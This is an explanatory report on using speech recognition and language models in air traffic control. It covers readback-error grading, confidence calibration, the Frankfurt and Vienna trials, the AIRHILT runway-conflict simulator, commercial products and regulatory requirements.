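| Correct | Exact, with filler words, or with numbers said differently | 300 |
| High | Wrong or missing speed or frequency, or missing condition | 300 |
| Critical | Wrong or missing critical value, such as an altitude, or wrong callsign | 300 |
| Extreme | Two or more critical items wrong | 100 |

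The most dangerous mistake is to rate an error as less serious than it is. Without examples, gpt-4o-mini did this for 459 of the 700 wrong readbacks and qwen-plus for only 49, although the two were almost equal at extracting instructions. A developer also needs to check how often a model gives the right risk level, because a model can avoid underrating errors by calling nearly everything dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B underrated only 31 readbacks but gave the right risk level for just 24.4% of all 1,000. After training, it was right for 93.6% but underrated 80.

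Both tests used text, so they leave out any changes the radio and the recogniser make to the words. The artificial readbacks also can't show how often each error would occur in real traffic.

### Confidence and abstention

A system can make fewer errors by answering only when it is confident, which researchers call abstention. Suppose it processes 1,000 calls and gives each answer a confidence:

| Confidence | Calls | Right | Wrong |
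|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 588 | 12 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |

If the system answers all 1,000 calls, it makes 122 errors (12.2%). If it answers only when its confidence is at least 90%, it handles 800 calls and makes 32 errors (4%). At a 98% threshold, it handles 600 calls and makes 12 errors (2%), but withholds 290 answers that would have been right.

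This system is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A common measure of miscalibration is

Calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of calls in group k and N is the total. Here it is zero. If the 600 most confident answers were in fact right only 90% of the time, the system would make 60 errors in them instead of 12, and nothing in its output would reveal the difference. A system calibrated on clear recordings could easily become overconfident on noisy ones. And if its confidence does fall correctly in noise, it will abstain most during difficult periods, leaving more work for people when they are busiest.

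Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe two trials whose designers made opposite choices. In the Spanish trial, the software highlighted an aircraft on the display only if it recognised the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. The designers expected it to identify 50 to 85% of callsigns. It identified none wrongly in real radio recordings from Spanish airspace, which included pilots from 29 airlines. Only two controllers took part in the accompanying simulation. They said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight if the software highlighted aircraft more often.

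The target for the Vienna system was to recognise more than 97% of callsigns and get under 1% wrong. It got about 0.6% wrong in a trial that used controllers' speech in a simulator, which is much easier to recognise than pilots' speech over a radio. Neither set of results shows whether the software's confidence was calibrated. Researchers could check this by grouping calls by confidence, as in the table above, and then doing the same for noisy and busy periods separately.

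### Uses in order of what an error costs

| Use | Possible cost of an error | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator training | A confusing exercise | Student or instructor |
| Archive search | A missed or misleading result | Analyst, by listening to the recording |
| Text shown to a pilot | A pilot follows the wrong clearance | Pilot or controller, within seconds |
| Alerts to a controller | A missed conflict or a distraction | Controller, within seconds |
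| Steering an autonomous aircraft | A collision | Possibly nobody |

Companies already sell speech recognition for simulator training. Halldale Group's *AI Voice Technology Enhances Air Traffic Simulation* describes ATVoice Enhanced, which the simulator company UFA released in September 2026. Its simulated pilots are designed to read back some headings, altitudes and runways wrongly, so that students learn to catch the errors. UFA's chief executive says the recognition is more than 98% accurate at real training centres, but doesn't say whether that is the share of words or of whole instructions recognised correctly.

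Archive search is the next step up. Midwest ATC, which runs more than 100 air traffic control facilities, plans to use Zee, an AI model from the air taxi developer Archer Aviation. *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* (Ryan, 2026) reports that staff will search transcripts alongside surveillance data for investigations, quality reviews and training. The companies have not given a date. *Oshkosh ATC Provider Plans AI Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that staff will also get "real-time event data". If controllers act on that data while handling traffic, the system belongs further down the table.

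Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University has a system suited to similar work. AIN's *Embry-Riddle Develops AI System To Enhance Aviation Radio Communications* reports that off-the-shelf recognisers had a word error rate of 80% on recordings from 12 busy US airports, and that the university's researchers reduced it to below 15%. A NASA-funded project now uses the system to extract cockpit speech from noisy recordings. Live uses, such as comparing instructions with what the aircraft does, are still only planned. At a 15% word error rate, a search for an exact three-word phrase would find only about 61% of the times it was said (0.85³) if errors fell at random. An investigator whose search finds nothing therefore can't conclude that nobody said the phrase.

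The transcription that Archer and Jeppesen ForeFlight announced on November 17, 2026 would give pilots text to read during flight. It is designed to run on an iPad without an internet connection, and Archer trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of radio traffic. Ryan reports that it is in initial testing and that the companies have released no accuracy figures. They also have not explained how the cockpit audio will reach the iPad, but expect to give more details in early 2027.

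Archer and Jeppesen ForeFlight justify their transcription product by saying that pilots make errors in more than 25% of readbacks when a transmission has four or more instructions, according to AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026). The most useful test would therefore measure the product's accuracy on those long transmissions separately, because an average over all calls would hide it. Wrong text does the most harm when it looks convincing enough that the pilot doesn't ask the controller to repeat the clearance.

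eVTOL Insights' *Archer Unveils Zee, Aviation-Specific AI Foundation Model* describes Zee as suitable for air taxis and uncrewed aircraft, but both announced products give information to people. The Georgia Tech predictor is designed for autonomous aircraft, but its errors are too large for planning close passes around other traffic.

### The Frankfurt apron trials

Apron controllers direct aircraft on the ground around the terminals. According to the German Aerospace Center (DLR) article *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control*, controllers at Frankfurt would have to enter every taxi clearance by hand from 2024. This would improve safety but add so much work that it might reduce the number of takeoffs and landings.

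*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2023) reports on 29 simulator runs in 2022, in which 14 controllers used software that entered clearances for them. The software got 91.8% of commands entirely right, and controllers made less than a sixth as many manual entries, including corrections, as they did without it. It recognised most types of command 87 to 98% of the time but did worse on "give way", which controllers phrase in many different ways. The average doesn't show this weakness, which is serious because the instruction is meant to keep two aircraft apart.

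The team had planned to let the software enter harmless commands directly and ask the controller to approve dangerous ones. To sort the commands, experts listed the ways each function could fail. They rated each failure from one to ten for severity, likelihood, and how likely someone was to detect it in time, then combined the ratings into a risk number.

Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues were surprised to find that no failure had an unacceptable risk, so the software entered every command that passed its plausibility checks. They give two reasons for this result. Apron controllers are not responsible for runways, where aircraft move faster and errors have worse effects. The system also had no automatic alarms, so a misheard command could not set off a false one. They expect a different result if either condition changes, so the analysis can't justify using the same software in a tower.

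The most critical command was the handover of an aircraft to another controller. If the software handed over an aircraft by mistake, it would discard the first controller's later commands to that aircraft, so the team added an undo button. They also considered overconfidence by asking what would happen if nobody corrected an error. This was worth asking because controllers in the trials did leave some errors uncorrected, and one said a wrong entry was fine if the pilot did the right thing.

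A system can reach an error rate of 0% by discarding every command, so an error rate is only meaningful together with the share of commands the system discards.

### AIRHILT

Using speech recognition to warn of runway conflicts is much riskier than using it to record taxi clearances, and real conflicts are too rare to test on. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built for testing these warnings. It combines radio calls, camera images and ADS-B data, and lets people play the pilots and controllers. Researchers can plug in different speech recognisers and warning programs and compare the results.

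In one scenario, a controller clears an arriving aircraft to land on runway 01. The pilot reads back runway 19, and the controller answers "roger" without noticing the error. The controller then clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01. Other scenarios include a cancelled takeoff clearance that the pilot never hears and a clearance given to the wrong callsign.

The sample warning program uses an adapted version of Whisper. If it is less than 80% confident in the details it extracts from a call, it asks for clarification. Fixed rules decide when to warn, and a language model only words the message. For ambiguous cases, the program calculates

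S = 0.50V + 0.35A + 0.15C

where V, A and C measure the evidence from cameras, radio and the general situation on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.50 produces an advisory and 0.75 a stronger caution. Without any camera evidence S can't exceed 0.50, so in fog this formula could produce an advisory at most, however clear the radio calls were. The fixed rules might still give a stronger warning.

So far Garib and colleagues have mainly measured delays, in ten runs of each type of runway conflict with varying noise and visibility. On average, the first warning came 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. The recogniser took 5.9 seconds to produce a transcript, while the cameras' detector took 0.4 seconds. An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 550 metres in 7.7 seconds. The researchers had not optimised the program for speed, so it could probably be made much faster.

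The results include no rates for missed conflicts or false warnings. Controlled studies with pilots and controllers have not yet been run, although the simulator is designed for them. The results therefore don't show whether a warning would prevent a collision, or whether people would start to ignore the warnings.

### What regulators ask for

EU Regulation 2017/373 requires a safety assessment before an air traffic service introduces new technology. The provider must show that operations will be at least as safe as before. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship to the user, where Level 1 assists a person and Level 2 works in a team with one. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues place their recognisers in Level 2A, in which the person and the software cooperate. Their assessment covers only the design stage, and they say providers must continue it with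 data from real operations.

In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA set out principles instead of binding requirements and favoured starting with low-risk uses. EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, formed a joint group to write a standard for developing aviation products that use machine learning.

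None of these sets a minimum accuracy for understanding radio speech, so the European project that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe wrote its own requirements:

| Measure | Controllers | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Commands recognised | Above 85% | Above 75% |
| Commands recognised wrongly | Below 2.5% | Below 5% |

The software should also identify the callsign in a controller's transmission within one second of the transmission ending, and must not highlight a callsign if the software's confidence is too low. At Vienna, 2.4% of the commands shown in the radar labels were wrong, just inside the limit, but the error rate for all commands was 2.8%.

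The limits are fairly loose because three controllers, designers and safety experts at a workshop judged that none of eight possible failures, such as highlighting the wrong aircraft, would significantly affect safety. That judgement depends on controllers and existing monitoring tools catching the errors. If another program used the output to predict conflicts, the provider would need a new assessment.

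### The risk of waiting

One argument for using these systems soon is that controllers already miss some wrong readbacks, and a missed error can kill people just as a software error can. If a tool catches some of these errors and adds few new dangers, waiting for near-perfect accuracy could lead to avoidable deaths. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues argue similarly from the Vienna results that researchers should put less effort into raising recognition rates and more into drawing controllers' attention to entries that may be wrong.

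One reason for restraint is that controllers may listen less carefully once software checks readbacks, so the errors it catches can't simply be added to those controllers already catch. Most alerts can also be false when real errors are rare. The good results come mainly from simulators. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully assess background noise, accents, radio interference or long-term use.

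Early use is easiest to justify for training and archive search, where people can check the output without time pressure. It is harder to justify for live alerts, and hardest for autonomous aircraft, where there may be nobody able to correct a mistake.

Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues suggest running the Frankfurt system in "shadow mode", in which it processes live traffic but controllers don't see its output. Experts could count the human errors it would have caught, the false alerts it would have raised and the mistakes it would have introduced, with real noise and accents. Shadow mode can't show how controllers would come to rely on the system, because nobody is using it. Measuring reliance requires long trials with people, including some in which researchers deliberately add mistakes to the system's output.
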